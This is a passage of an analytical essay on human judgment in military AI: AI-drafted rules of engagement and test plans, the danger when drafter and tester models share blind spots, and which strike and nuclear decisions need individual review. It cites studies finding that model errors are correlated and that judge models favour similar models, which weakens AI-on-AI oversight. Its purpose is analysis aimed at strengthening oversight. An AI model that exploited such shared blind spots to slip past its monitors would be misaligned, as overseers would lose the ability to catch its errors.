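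An adversary creates a deeper problem because the one-in-a-billion calculation assumes that failures happen by chance. Two sensors that each fail once in 100,000 hours rarely fail together by accident, but an enemy with a suitable jammer can blind both at once. The chance of losing both is then the chance that the enemy uses the jammer. The FAA excludes sabotage and other intentional acts from this analysis, and aviation has separate security standards. Deliberate interference is a normal part of a weapon's use, so a failure rate from peacetime trials cannot play the same role in its approval.

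The rule against single failures applies better to military AI because designers can ask what happens when a part fails or an enemy fools it without estimating how likely that is. They could require a weapon to hold fire unless two different kinds of sensor both identify an object as a tank. An enemy could still fool the weapon, but would have to deceive both kinds of sensor.

### Pilots and doctors still decide

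Certification lets engineers settle many questions that crews once had to handle, but it has not removed the captain. The day before the Lion Air crash, the same aircraft had the same fault on a flight to Jakarta. A third pilot riding in the cockpit recognized the problem and told the crew to use the switches that cut power to the stabilizer's motor, and the aircraft landed safely. The captain later reported other warnings but did not mention using the switches, so the next crew did not learn what had saved the flight.

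Better pilots might not have prevented the crashes, because Boeing had left MCAS out of the manual and assumed a reaction time that its own test pilot had failed to meet. Chesley Sullenberger, who landed an airliner on the Hudson River in 2009, told the committee that pilots must be able to handle emergencies, but that designers should first build aircraft without hidden traps. The Joint Authorities Technical Review likewise recommends that designers remove hazards where they can and rely as little as possible on pilots as the main safeguard.

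In medicine, doctors normally decide what to do with a device's output, considering symptoms and medical history that may not be available to the software. One narrow exception is software the FDA authorized in 2018, which screens photographs of the eye for diabetic disease without a doctor interpreting them. It checks for one condition in a defined group of patients, and those with a positive result go to a specialist for diagnosis.

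These systems are therefore weak evidence that approving a design can generally replace judgment about particular cases. They do support letting machines act alone on narrow tasks that testers can describe and check. Intercepting missiles at sea is closer to such a task than searching a valley for tanks. Where a design still depends on a person's response, approval should be based on response times measured in operators like its future users while several alarms compete for their attention.

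## What if AI drafts the doctrine, the rules and the test plans?

Certification in aviation and medicine assumes that people write a product's requirements and design its tests. Governments that rely on advance judgment likewise assume that people write the doctrine, rules of engagement and test plans for weapons. Language models now do some of this drafting. Nearly all the public evidence of this comes from the United States, and it is much stronger for some kinds of text than for others.

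### Reported use, trials and predictions

The US Army's doctrine writers at Fort Leavenworth, Kansas, use language models to find historical examples, edit prose and start drafts. Stenson (2026), in *Army doctrine writers embrace AI to speed knowledge to the force*, reports that in one case they kept one sentence of the three paragraphs a model produced. Their director, Richard Creed, promises that "Humans will review every line". Another use gives the software more influence over content. Task & Purpose's *Your next Army Field Manual might be written with AI* describes how Lieutenant Colonel Scott McMahan gives a tool as many as 30 reports and asks what they have in common. Experts check the resulting text, but by then the software has already influenced which lessons the writers consider.

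The Air Force's AI Flight Test Assistant drafts test plans and hazard analyses, which engineers must review and finish. More than 800 people are experimenting with it, according to Cloys in *From weeks to minutes*. One operational tester used it to draft test measures, the criteria for judging whether a system works in realistic use. This took more than 20 hours by hand, but the tool produced a first draft in under two hours, with less than five minutes of human input at the start. These figures leave out the time the tester then spent on review, which matters most for deciding whether a person really judged the measures.

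The Army's AI tool for evaluation plans is only a prototype, though it won an internal competition in 2025. Bader, whose team built it, wants to go further. *Solving The Wrong Problem* (Bader, 2026) describes a future system that would draft the plan for each new programme and identify likely failures, while evaluators would refine or override its suggestions.

AI-drafted orders are also at the trial stage. In an April 2026 exercise in Louisiana, a brigade of the 101st Airborne Division used AI to help write three complete operations orders, each in about 23 hours, according to three of its officers writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point. But the brigade kept AI out of designing the plan itself. Breaking Defense's *Army Air Assault brigade found AI tools ill-suited to tactical planning* (2026) quotes its commander, Colonel Ryan Bell, as saying that language models "don't really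 understand three-dimensional space".

An Air Force trial at Nellis in 2025 produced better results for AI planning. *The Machine Staff* (Richards and Arrington, 2026) reports that a system took under a minute to produce plans rated 97% viable, while human planners took about 19 minutes to produce plans rated 48% viable. However, the vendor had cleaned up the data beforehand, and the trial lasted only two weeks.

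No armed force is publicly known to have used AI to draft rules of engagement. This is weak evidence that none has, since governments keep many of these rules secret. In *From Strategy to Orders*, Vestner (2023) predicted that AI might help officials to coordinate, implement and "eventually define" the rules, once people had supplied the objectives and limits. Vestner also expected people to keep writing doctrine and AI mostly to help evaluate it, but the Army's doctrine writers have already used AI for slightly more than that.

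Most headquarters have changed less than these examples suggest. Canter (2026) writes in *Automating the Action Officer* that the typical Pentagon staff officer still does essentially the same work as in 1956.

### The Pentagon's rules for AI-written software

The Department of War has set rules for one kind of AI drafting, the writing of software. Under its *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), in force since 8 September, AI-generated code counts as "unverified input". A person must review and approve any AI-generated change to functions that are critical to safety or security. Automated tests written by AI must go through the same review as human-written code, or a similar one. Teams must also record which models, versions and significant datasets they used to generate or test the software.

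Developers remain fully accountable for the code. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*, takes this to mean that staff could be "on the hook" if things go badly. Ben Green's warning about human overseers applies to these developers if they don't have enough time to check the code.

The instruction covers the software in weapons but not doctrine, orders or rules of engagement. Its section on AI does not forbid a team from using the same model to write both the code and the tests, though the team's records should reveal it. The DoW requires periodic independent tests by government staff, but these concern cybersecurity and would not show whether a drone mistakes a bus for a tank. Operational testers would have to find that out, and the instruction tells them to accept validated results from automated tests as part of their evidence.

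### One signature, thousands of decisions

Suppose the staff planning the attack on the tanks ask a language model to draft rules of engagement. The draft is 60 pages long, and one line permits attacks on "tanks and their support vehicles". A commander signs it. Planners then configure the targeting software to treat one model of fuel lorry as a support vehicle, although local fuel companies also use it. Over the campaign the software proposes 5,000 vehicles as targets, and operators approve every lorry among them because it fits the signed rule.

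The records show one commander's signature and 5,000 individual approvals, yet nobody has considered whether a lorry of that model is likely to be military. The operators relied on the rule and the commander relied on the draft, so there was little human judgment at either level. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) describes how American forces already use AI for individual strikes in the war with Iran. AI-drafted rules would therefore add a second weak point to the one that experiments on automation bias have already exposed.

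Commanders have always signed text that other people wrote. Lawyers usually draft rules of engagement, often from standard templates. At least one person has probably thought about each provision, even if a busy general barely reads them. But if a model wrote the line about support vehicles and the commander did not weigh it, no person has thought about that provision.

An officer reviewing draft rules may also never think of a question the draft omits, such as what should happen when a tank crew surrenders. The officer would have had to ask it when writing the rules from scratch, but a fluent draft looks complete. Models also produce polished paragraphs with unmarked factual errors, a related problem that the brigade's officers call "hidden confidence".

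Comparing how long a commander took to approve rules with how long they take to read can expose some nominal approvals. Sixty pages of 300 words each take 75 minutes to read at 240 words a minute, so a commander who signs after 20 minutes has not read them all. The problem grows if drafting becomes so easy that staff can reissue the rules constantly. Vestner warns that oversight may become difficult if AI enables more nuanced rules that change more quickly. If staff issued a new version every hour, reading each in full would take 30 hours a day. Commanders could read only the changes, but a small change can alter what the other 59 pages permit.

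### Blind spots that drafter and tester share

Testing should catch what reviewers miss. How much it catches depends on whether the tester overlooks the same things as the drafter.

Suppose the drafter of a set of rules fails to provide for 5% of dangerous cases, and the tester also misses 5%. If their mistakes are independent, both miss

0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, or 0.25% of the cases.

Now suppose the tester shares 80% of the drafter's blind spots, perhaps because both are versions of the same language model. Then both miss

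0.05 × 0.80 = 0.04, or 4% of the cases.

That is sixteen times as many, although neither the drafter nor the tester has become less accurate. The table shows how the result changes with the overlap.

| Share of the drafter's blind spots that the tester has too | Cases both miss, out of 10,000 dangerous ones |
|---|---|
| 5% (independent mistakes) | 25 |
| 20% | 100 |
| 50% | 250 |
| 80% | 400 |
| 100% | 500 |

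If the tester shares 80% of the drafter's 500 mistakes, the test removes only 100 of them. An ordinary accuracy score would not reveal this overlap, because the tester still finds 95% of all dangerous cases. Somebody has to try the tester on the cases that the drafter missed.

A less accurate tester can therefore be more useful if their mistakes are independent of the drafter's. Such a tester who misses 20% of dangerous cases leaves 100 undetected instead of 400.

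The 80% is an assumption, but language models tend to make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one dataset, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If each question had three equally tempting wrong answers, they would agree by chance about 33% of the time. The larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies built them, so buying the tester from another vendor may help less than officials expect.

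*Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight* adds that models used as judges give higher scores to models similar to themselves. Its researchers analysed more than 130 models and found that errors became more alike as the models improved, The Decoder reports. Neither study used military tasks, and the 60% figure measures agreement on wrong answers, not the overlap in the table. Both studies still give armed forces good reason to demand evidence of independence, as aviation regulators do.

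People share blind spots too, especially if they trained at the same schools and read the same manuals. An AI tester could share fewer blind spots with a human drafter than the drafter's colleague does. The calculation is therefore a stronger argument against using similar models for both drafting and testing than against using AI for only one of them.

### What AI drafting can do better

Staff can't practically check a long set of rules for every contradiction. One provision might permit attacks on any vehicle leaving an enemy base while another protects ambulances, which leaves a soldier unsure what to do about an ambulance leaving the base. Sixty provisions form 1,770 pairs, and a lawyer who spent two minutes on each pair would need 59 hours. Software can check every pair in minutes and flag possible contradictions for a person to resolve.

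SWCS, the US Army's special warfare school, describes a similar use in exercises, where changing one event can affect thousands of pages of orders, backstories and intelligence. A language model can help keep them consistent. In the Louisiana exercise, the brigade's executive officer used an AI tool to generate awkward questions about the plan, such as what would happen to the artillery support if the main force broke through thirty minutes early. Similar questions about rules of engagement could uncover cases the staff had not considered.

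AI might also question an order when a subordinate would hesitate to. In December 2025 the Pentagon's new chatbot described a reported order to kill two survivors of a boat strike as clearly illegal, according to Wilkins in *Hegseth's New Pentagon AI*. Such an answer could prompt an officer to consult a lawyer, though it doesn't determine whether the order is legal.

Faster drafting can also give people more time to think. Colonel Bell said his battalions had their defences ready 72 hours early and used the time to rehearse and improve them. If commanders spend the saved time examining AI-drafted rules, their approval could become more substantive, but it will become less so if they use the time to issue more orders.

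Using AI to check rules that people wrote is safer than using it to write them. If it reports a contradiction that isn't there, a lawyer wastes a few minutes, but a bad rule that it writes will take effect if nobody notices the problem.

### Intent, independent tests and a record of origin

People can state what they want before asking for a draft. The brigade's plans officer described the defence at a map for twenty minutes while software transcribed the description. Thirty minutes later, the staff had a draft order based on the transcript. They could compare the draft with the transcript to see where it departed from what the officer had said.

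Stating intent first makes the human judgment visible but doesn't guarantee a correct text. During the exercise the staff found wrong unit names, reversed phase lines (the lines on a map that coordinate an advance), invented control measures and travel times off by 30 to 60 minutes. They caught these errors because the section chiefs treated every draft as unchecked. The stated intent may also have gaps. If nobody mentions surrender at the map, the draft may omit it, or the model may supply a plausible rule that no officer chose.

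The stated intent must also come from a person. Instructions for a US Army practicum, published by the military media service DVIDS, require the model Claude to ask for the unit, the commander's priority questions and other context before drafting. Claude must also ask whether there is an existing order or intelligence estimate to draw on. If another model wrote that order, the new draft may rest on intentions that no person formed.

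Somebody who hasn't seen the draft can keep the tests independent by listing dangerous cases from the law, past accidents and local knowledge. For the valley, the list might include a civilian fuel delivery, an ambulance leaving the enemy base and a crew climbing out of a tank. Having one AI tool write the rules and another write the tests from the same documents would not make the tests independent, because a danger missing from the documents could be missing from both. Officials can also check reviewers by planting errors in a draft, as testers can among proposed targets. If reviewers find only 12 of 20 planted errors, they have probably missed many real ones too.

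A record of origin helps mainly after something has gone wrong. For each provision, it would name the model and version that drafted it, the instructions the model received, and the person who evaluated the result. Investigators who trace a bad rule to one model could then find every other rule it drafted. The Pentagon already requires part of this for software, and Code.mil's *Fundamentals for Designing an AI-Augmented Tool Chain* advises teams to track versions of their prompts and audit them, as they would with code. The brigade's officers also want named validators for each type of document.

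Such records can also show whether reviewers ever reject anything. At the Navy's Dahlgren weapons centre, teams reject about 70% of AI-generated code before it goes into use, according to GovCIO Media's *Federal Developers Treat AI Like a Junior Engineer*. That suggests real scrutiny, though it may also mean the code was poor. If the rate later fell to 10%, either the model had improved or the reviewers had become less careful, and planting errors in the code would help show which.

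These safeguards depend on people who know the subject. Stenson reports that when AI used an outdated manual to write a question for a doctrine test, the mistake was caught only because the person preparing the test was an expert. Richards and Arrington expect AI to allow smaller headquarters, but warn against removing too much human expertise. The Army is developing a drafting tool that it expects to be especially helpful at its specialist centres, where staff and time are often scarce, but those centres may also be the least able to review every line.

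## Which decisions must stay individually substantive?

Armed forces have few experts who can review every line of a draft rule and few officers with time to weigh a single strike. If a force requires individual judgment for every decision, people will approve many of them without real review. It therefore has to choose which decisions need that judgment most and keep enough time free for them.

### When is a rule worth writing?

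Legal scholars distinguish rules, whose content lawmakers settle beforehand, from standards, whose content people work out case by case. A speed limit of 55 miles an hour is a rule, while a duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, argues that rules usually take more work to create, while standards take more work to apply, both for people deciding how to act and for the courts that later judge them. Rules are therefore worth the extra work when similar cases recur often, because people do the hard thinking once and reuse it.

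A simple version of this comparison works for strikes. Suppose staff need *R* hours to write and test a rule that will govern *N* cases, and an officer needs *s* hours to judge one case. The rule decides a share *d* of the cases wrongly, and the officer a share *e*. If avoiding one mistake is worth *H* hours of work, the rule is better when

*R*/*N* + *d* × *H* < *s* + *e* × *H*

Suppose the rule takes 1,000 hours to write, an officer takes half an hour to decide each case, and both make equally many mistakes. Over 10,000 cases, the rule takes six minutes per case, much less than the officer. Over 100 cases, it takes ten hours per case, so having the officer decide each one is more efficient.

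Now suppose avoiding a mistake is worth 5,000 hours, and the rule is wrong in 2% of the 10,000 cases while officers are wrong in 1%. The total is about 100 hours per case for the rule and 50 for the officers, so the officers are the better choice even though they take longer. If they were wrong in 3% of cases, the rule would be better. When mistakes are grave, the comparison depends almost entirely on whether the rule or the officer makes fewer of them, and the experiments on automation bias suggest that it may not be the officer.

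Kaplow also distinguishes when people settle a rule's content from how detailed the rule is. A rule can have many exceptions, and a standard can be very simple. So if a rule lets drones attack a tank whose crew is climbing out, one remedy is to make the rule more detailed. But the more the cases vary, the more exceptions its writers will miss.

### Four further criteria

Recurrence and variation alone would not settle which strikes need individual judgment; the most obvious other factor is whether mistakes can be reversed. A tax office can apply a crude rule to millions of people because those it treats wrongly can appeal and get their money back. The harm from a mistaken strike can't be undone, so someone has to notice beforehand when a rule gives the wrong result.

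Some facts also become knowable only at the time, such as who is in a house on a particular night. In the Minab school strike, old information looked current. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, quote the technology scholar Kevin Baker, who wrote that "people failed to update a database" and that others built a system fast enough to make the failure lethal. Baker dates the building's separation from the Iranian base to 2016 at the latest, about ten years before the strike. A person who reviews a case adds little without newer facts than the rule's writers had.

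A decision can also be left open because it depends on contested values. Well-informed people can agree on every fact about a bridge and still disagree about whether destroying it is worth eight civilian lives. Fixing a limit on civilian deaths in advance hides that disagreement. If a named commander has to decide, he or she must at least give reasons and answer for them.

The last criterion, time to decide, affects whether individual judgment is possible, not whether it is needed. If a decision needs individual judgment but there is no time for it, a force can either decide by a rule set in advance or not attack. Using a rule is reasonable when the enemy caused the time pressure, for example by firing a missile, but much less reasonable when the force caused it by buying faster weapons or setting a daily quota of targets.

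### Mandatory death sentences

American courts have faced a similar question about whether a law can fix death sentences in advance. In 1974 North Carolina made death the automatic sentence for first-degree murder. The U.S. Supreme Court ended this practice in *Woodson v. North Carolina* (1976), a case that began when four men robbed a shop. Two went inside, where one of them shot the cashier dead. James Woodson stayed in the car as a lookout. According to the prosecution's own evidence, another robber, Luby Waxton, had hit Woodson and threatened to kill him to make him come along. Leonard Tucker, who had gone into the shop, pleaded guilty to lesser crimes and received 20 to 30 years in prison. Woodson was sentenced to death because the law required it, and nobody was allowed to consider whether he deserved it.

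The court struck down the law by five votes to four. Three of the five justices said that a court must consider the particular offender and offence before it imposes death. They wrote that the automatic sentence treated convicts as "members of a faceless, undifferentiated mass". They also reasoned that because death is final, deciding that it is the right punishment requires greater reliability.

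The justices also noted that American juries had often refused to convict people who were plainly guilty because they thought the death penalty too harsh. They concluded that mandatory sentences had only "papered over" the juries' discretion, which continued without guidance or review. A rigid limit on civilian deaths could have a similar effect. An officer who is convinced that a strike is right may lower the estimate from 32 deaths to 29 to get under a limit of 30. The officer is then still using individual judgment, but in the estimate, where nobody will examine it.

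Justice William Rehnquist, who dissented, pointed out that considering each case individually makes outcomes less consistent. Under the court's decisions that day, a murderer would escape the death penalty in North Carolina, while an identical one convicted on the same evidence could be executed in Georgia. Likewise, two officers who judge strikes case by case will sometimes treat similar villages differently.

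The comparison fits war badly. Woodson was a prisoner, so waiting for a proper decision endangered nobody. He faced punishment for something he had done, whereas soldiers may attack enemy soldiers for their status alone. He also had a lawyer. The ruling therefore does not show that the law of war requires individual consideration of every target. Its reasoning is most relevant when a force selects a particular person for what he has supposedly done and has time to check.

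### The rule against rigid policies

English law is less demanding. When Parliament gives officials discretion, they may adopt a policy for using it but must not refuse to consider exceptions. The leading case is the House of Lords' *British Oxygen Co Ltd v Minister of Technology* (1970). A company had spent more than £4 million on gas cylinders that cost about £20 each, and the ministry would not pay investment grants on items under £25. Lord Reid accepted that a policy could be so precise that it amounted to a rule, as long as officials were "always willing to listen to anyone with something new to say".

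A recent example is the Court of Appeal's decision in *Hippolyte v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2025). Jeanell Hippolyte, who was born in St Lucia, applied to stay in Britain under a scheme for long-settled Commonwealth migrants and their children. Officials refused because she had not lived there continuously, and never considered whether to waive that condition. Courts look at practice as well as wording, so a policy written without exceptions can be lawful if officials are prepared to make them, and one that mentions exceptions can be unlawful if officials never consider any. Hippolyte won her appeal, although officials may still refuse her after considering the case properly, according to Capsticks' *Discretion restated* (2026). The law firm expects AI to increase automated decisions and warns against letting a "computer says no" approach take over.

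A force can combine advance judgment with individual judgment well by deciding most cases by rule, as long as somebody can receive new facts and depart from the rule because of them. In October 2015, American officers received new facts during an attack but did not act on them in time. An American gunship fired on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, run by the charity Médecins Sans Frontières, killing 42 people. The crew had mistaken it for another building. The charity had already given American forces the hospital's coordinates, and its staff phoned an American officer about 12 minutes into the attack. General John Campbell, the American commander, later said that headquarters took 17 more minutes to realize the mistake, and by then the gunship had stopped firing.

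However, the English rule depends on a hearing, which is rarely possible in war because most people under attack can't phone anyone. Its usual remedy, in which a court cancels a refusal and tells officials to decide again, also comes too late for a strike.

The rule also does not bind the British government when it goes to war. English law applies it to powers that Parliament has granted, and the courts have declined to extend it to prerogative powers, which the Crown holds without any statute. Poole, in *The Strange Death of Prerogative in England*, associates these powers with war and peace, among other things. Daly criticizes the exemption in *Fettering the Prerogative*, arguing that once a government uses such a power and affects people's legal position, shutting out exceptions is just as unfair as it is under a statute. The courts have not accepted this argument, so armed forces would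 have to adopt the rule as policy.

### Eight decisions

The table applies the criteria to eight decisions. Its last column shows where most of the judgment should lie.

| Decision | What people may learn only at the time | Usual time to decide | Where judgment should mainly lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shooting down missiles aimed at a ship | Whether friendly or civilian aircraft are near | Seconds | In advance |
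| Attacking enemy radars | Who is beside the radar | Minutes to hours | In advance in empty areas, otherwise individual |
| Killing a named person at home | Whether it is the right person, and who else is inside | Hours to days | Individual |
| Attacking a hospital said to have lost protection | Whether the enemy has stopped misusing it | Hours | Individual |
| A strike with high expected civilian deaths | Who is present, and what the target is still worth | Hours | Individual, by a senior commander |
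| Opening hostilities | What the other side intends | Days or longer | Individual, by political leaders |
| Launching nuclear weapons | Whether a reported attack is real | Perhaps minutes | Individual, by the head of state or government |
| Loosening the rules | Whether the reason for the old rule still holds | Days or longer | Individual, by whoever set the rule |

Missile attacks on ships are much alike, and the enemy causes the time pressure. Even so, someone must judge each time whether to switch on automatic fire, because a rule that is safe in mid-ocean may be deadly when the ship is under an airliner's route.

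Strikes on enemy radars are a borderline case. A radar's signals identify it well but don't show who or what is nearby. A commander can authorize strikes on any enemy radar in a stretch of desert that staff have just examined. In a town, an officer should look at each site before a strike, unless the radar is already guiding a missile towards an aircraft.

A decision to strike a named person at home meets nearly every condition for individual judgment. Profiles of people go out of date quickly, the evidence against each person differs, and relatives are likely to be in the house. There is also usually time to review the evidence, since someone who sleeps at home tonight will often sleep there tomorrow. A substantive approval would require the officer to see the evidence that put the person on the list and recent information about who is in the house.

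Hospitals are unusual among targets because the law itself requires a case-by-case procedure before an attack. A hospital that fighters use for acts harmful to the enemy can lose its protection, but only if the misuse continues after the attacker has given a warning, with a reasonable time limit where appropriate. A rule written in advance can't establish whether the fighters left after the warning. Somebody has to find out, and then judge whether an attack would still harm patients excessively.

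### Who approves a strike that may kill many civilians?

Armed forces often require higher-level approval for strikes expected to kill many civilians. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American air commanders needed the defense secretary's permission for any strike expected to kill more than 30 civilians. This kind of threshold sets in advance who decides, but leaves the decision itself open. The allowances reportedly used with Lavender instead set how many civilian deaths officers could accept.

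But sending a decision to a higher authority does not guarantee that anyone weighs it. The New York Times reported in July 2003 that commanders had proposed more than 50 strikes above the threshold requiring the defense secretary's approval, and that all of them were approved. Perhaps staff had already dropped the bad proposals, or approval had become a formality. A record of the defense secretary's questions, and of any proposals that changed as a result, would help show which explanation is right.

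Using the expected number of deaths can also obscure a small chance of many deaths. Suppose a building is probably empty, but there is a 5% chance that 200 people are sheltering in the basement. The expected number of deaths is 0.05 × 200 = 10, well below the threshold of 30, so the strike would not go to the defense secretary. Nor would any of ten strikes with 29 expected deaths each, although together they add up to 290. A better rule would also send a strike upwards if its worst plausible outcome is grave, or if the total expected deaths for the operation pass a set number.

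### Opening hostilities

Governments seldom start wars, and each case is different. Whether a war is justified is also deeply contested. The US Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, but presidents have often used force without a declaration. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer report that Senator Mark Kelly voted against this year's defense bill partly because President Trump had defied Congress in going to war with Iran. People disagree about who should decide to go to war, but hardly anyone proposes leaving that decision to a rule built into a weapon.

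Fighting could still start by accident. Suppose two rival navies patrol the same strait in peacetime, and both have authorized their systems to fire back automatically at the source of any attack, a rule each captain could justify as self-defence. One system mistakes a drone's signal for a missile and fires. The other fires back, and within a minute ships are burning on both sides, although no person has decided to fight.

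The remedy is to separate defense from retaliation. A ship's crew can let a system shoot down whatever is about to hit them. A counterattack on the ship that fired can usually wait for a person to decide, because destroying the attacker does not stop a missile already in flight. If more missiles are likely to follow, waiting is more dangerous and the captain may have to decide quickly, but can still consider whether the first shot was a mistake.

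### Nuclear launch

In the United States, the president alone can order the use of nuclear weapons, and no law requires anyone else to agree. Officers check that the order is authentic and then carry it out. The Biden administration's 2022 nuclear policy review promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing the president's decisions to start or stop using nuclear weapons.

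Congress then put part of this into the annual defense act, which Biden signed on 23 December 2024, according to the Arms Control Association's *Defense Policy Bill Sets Stage for Nuclear Expansion*. *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638* declares it American policy that the use of AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle of "requiring positive human actions" to carry out the president's decisions on nuclear weapons. The section is a statement of policy and sets no penalty or procedure for enforcing it.

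The United States and China took a similar position on 16 November 2024, when Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Nextgov's *FY2025 NDAA angles to enhance DOD’s AI and quantum sciences capabilities* (2024) linked the provision in the defense act to this shared position. The two leaders did not define human control or agree on any way to verify it. Their statement still shows that rivals who agree on little else about military AI could agree on human control over this decision.

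The Senate committee's defense bill for 2027 would go further and prohibit using autonomous technology and AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed, in a separate bill, banning AI from choosing nuclear targets, but the Arms Control Association notes that the committee's bill would not do this. By mid-October 2026 the full House had passed its version, but the Senate's had only got through committee (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*).

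None of these texts ensures that the human decision would be substantive. An officer who turns a key on command takes a positive human action without weighing anything. A president might have only a few minutes to respond to a warning of incoming missiles, and could do little more than accept the warning system's report. Section 1638 even supports the use of AI in early-warning networks, although it calls for care. Better software might reduce false alarms, but if the president cannot tell why the system reports an attack, a ban on AI at the moment of launch keeps only the last step under human control.

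On 26 September 1983 a Soviet satellite system indicated that five American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told superiors it was a false alarm. He thought a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, and ground radars had detected nothing. The satellites had picked up sunlight reflected from clouds. Petrov had information from outside the system and a reason to doubt it, and a rule requiring human action would not have provided either.

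The shortage of time is partly a choice. Missiles in fixed silos may be lost if the president waits, but submarines at sea would very probably survive a first strike and could retaliate hours or days later. A government that does not plan to launch on warning can give its leader much longer to decide.

### Loosening the rules themselves

A change to a rule can affect thousands of strikes, so it deserves more attention than any one of them. If staff spend 1,000 hours examining a change that will govern 5,000 strikes, they spend only 12 minutes per strike. By Kaplow's reasoning, advance judgment takes the least effort per decision in cases like this, provided somebody really exercises it.

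Tightening a rule needs less protection than loosening one. Software could safely shrink a drone's search area when it detects unexpected traffic, since a mistake would usually mean a missed target. The software should not be able to enlarge the area, lower the score at which a person becomes a target, or add a vehicle to the list of permitted targets. For some weapons, such as a ship's missile defences, tightening can also be dangerous.

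People can loosen rules at every level. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer report that the White House memorandum of June 2026 told the Pentagon to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" of AI. Some barriers probably are unnecessary, but officials can only find out which by considering why each safeguard exists. A general order to go faster encourages them to remove several at once. They should have to record what each safeguard was meant to prevent, what has changed since, and who accepted the added risk.

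### Ten reviewers and 1,000 proposals

Any list of decisions for individual judgment has to fit the number of people available. Suppose a targeting cell has ten reviewers who each work eight hours a day without a break. They have

10 × 8 × 60 = 4,800 minutes

If software proposes 1,000 targets a day, ten reviewers working eight hours each can spend an average of 4.8 minutes on each target. If a proper review takes half an hour, they can examine only 160. The force would need 63 reviewers to examine all 1,000 properly.

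A commander with ten reviewers could divide the work unevenly. If 100 difficult proposals get half an hour each, the other 900 get two minutes each. Two minutes may be enough to confirm that a radar stands in open desert, but not to judge the evidence against a person. This division makes sense only if a well-tested advance rule could almost decide those 900 cases without a reviewer.

Somebody also has to sort the proposals, and mistakes in sorting are dangerous. If software puts 2% of the difficult cases in the easy pile, those cases will get two minutes of review instead of half an hour. Reviewers should therefore examine a random sample of the easy pile in full. Checking 20 a day at half an hour each would take ten hours, or an eighth of the cell's time.

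When there are more difficult cases than reviewers can handle, the rest should wait. The number of strikes requiring individual judgment that can go ahead is then limited by how many reviews people can do, even if software proposes 5,000 targets instead of 1,000. This limit is a real military disadvantage, and commanders will be tempted to shorten the reviews to avoid it. If they do, they should at least stop counting those approvals as a safeguard.

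### What if waiting costs lives?

Defenders of faster weapons object that any fixed list of this kind will sometimes get people killed. Suppose software flags 100 vehicles as rocket launchers, and real launchers drive away within ten minutes, so a half-hour review would let them all escape. Suppose also that 90 of the vehicles are launchers that would each kill two people after escaping, and the other ten are civilian lorries carrying three people each. Waiting leads to 180 deaths, while attacking at once kills 30 civilians. In this example, individual review does much more harm than good.

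The result depends on how often the software is right. If only 30 of the vehicles are launchers, attacking at once prevents 60 deaths and causes 210. In this example, the deaths prevented equal the deaths caused when 60% of the flagged vehicles are launchers. Commanders have a duty to verify targets, so they cannot decide simply by adding up deaths. But the example shows that speed can protect people as well as endanger them, and that anyone who argues for speed needs evidence about the software's accuracy.

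A substantive approval also does not have to take half an hour. If an officer has live video, knows the area and has the authority to refuse, two minutes may be enough to see that a "launcher" is a lorry carrying pipes. A cell could keep two of its ten reviewers free for urgent cases. This would cut half-hour reviews from 160 to 128 a day, which seems a reasonable trade-off.

The English rule against rigid policies also applies to the list. A requirement to judge every case of one kind individually is also a decision made in advance, and the people who write it can't foresee every emergency. A force could let a named commander suspend the requirement for a particular threat and a short period, after explaining why waiting is more dangerous. Others would then review each strike made under the exception. Nuclear launch should have no such exception, because a mistake could kill millions and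 a force with submarines at sea can still retaliate if it waits.

Commanders who are judged on the number of targets they hit will readily call strikes emergencies, so the force should count how often they use that exception. If most strikes on houses over a month were classed as emergencies, reviewers are no longer protecting the people inside, and senior commanders have to decide openly whether to change the rule or slow the campaign.
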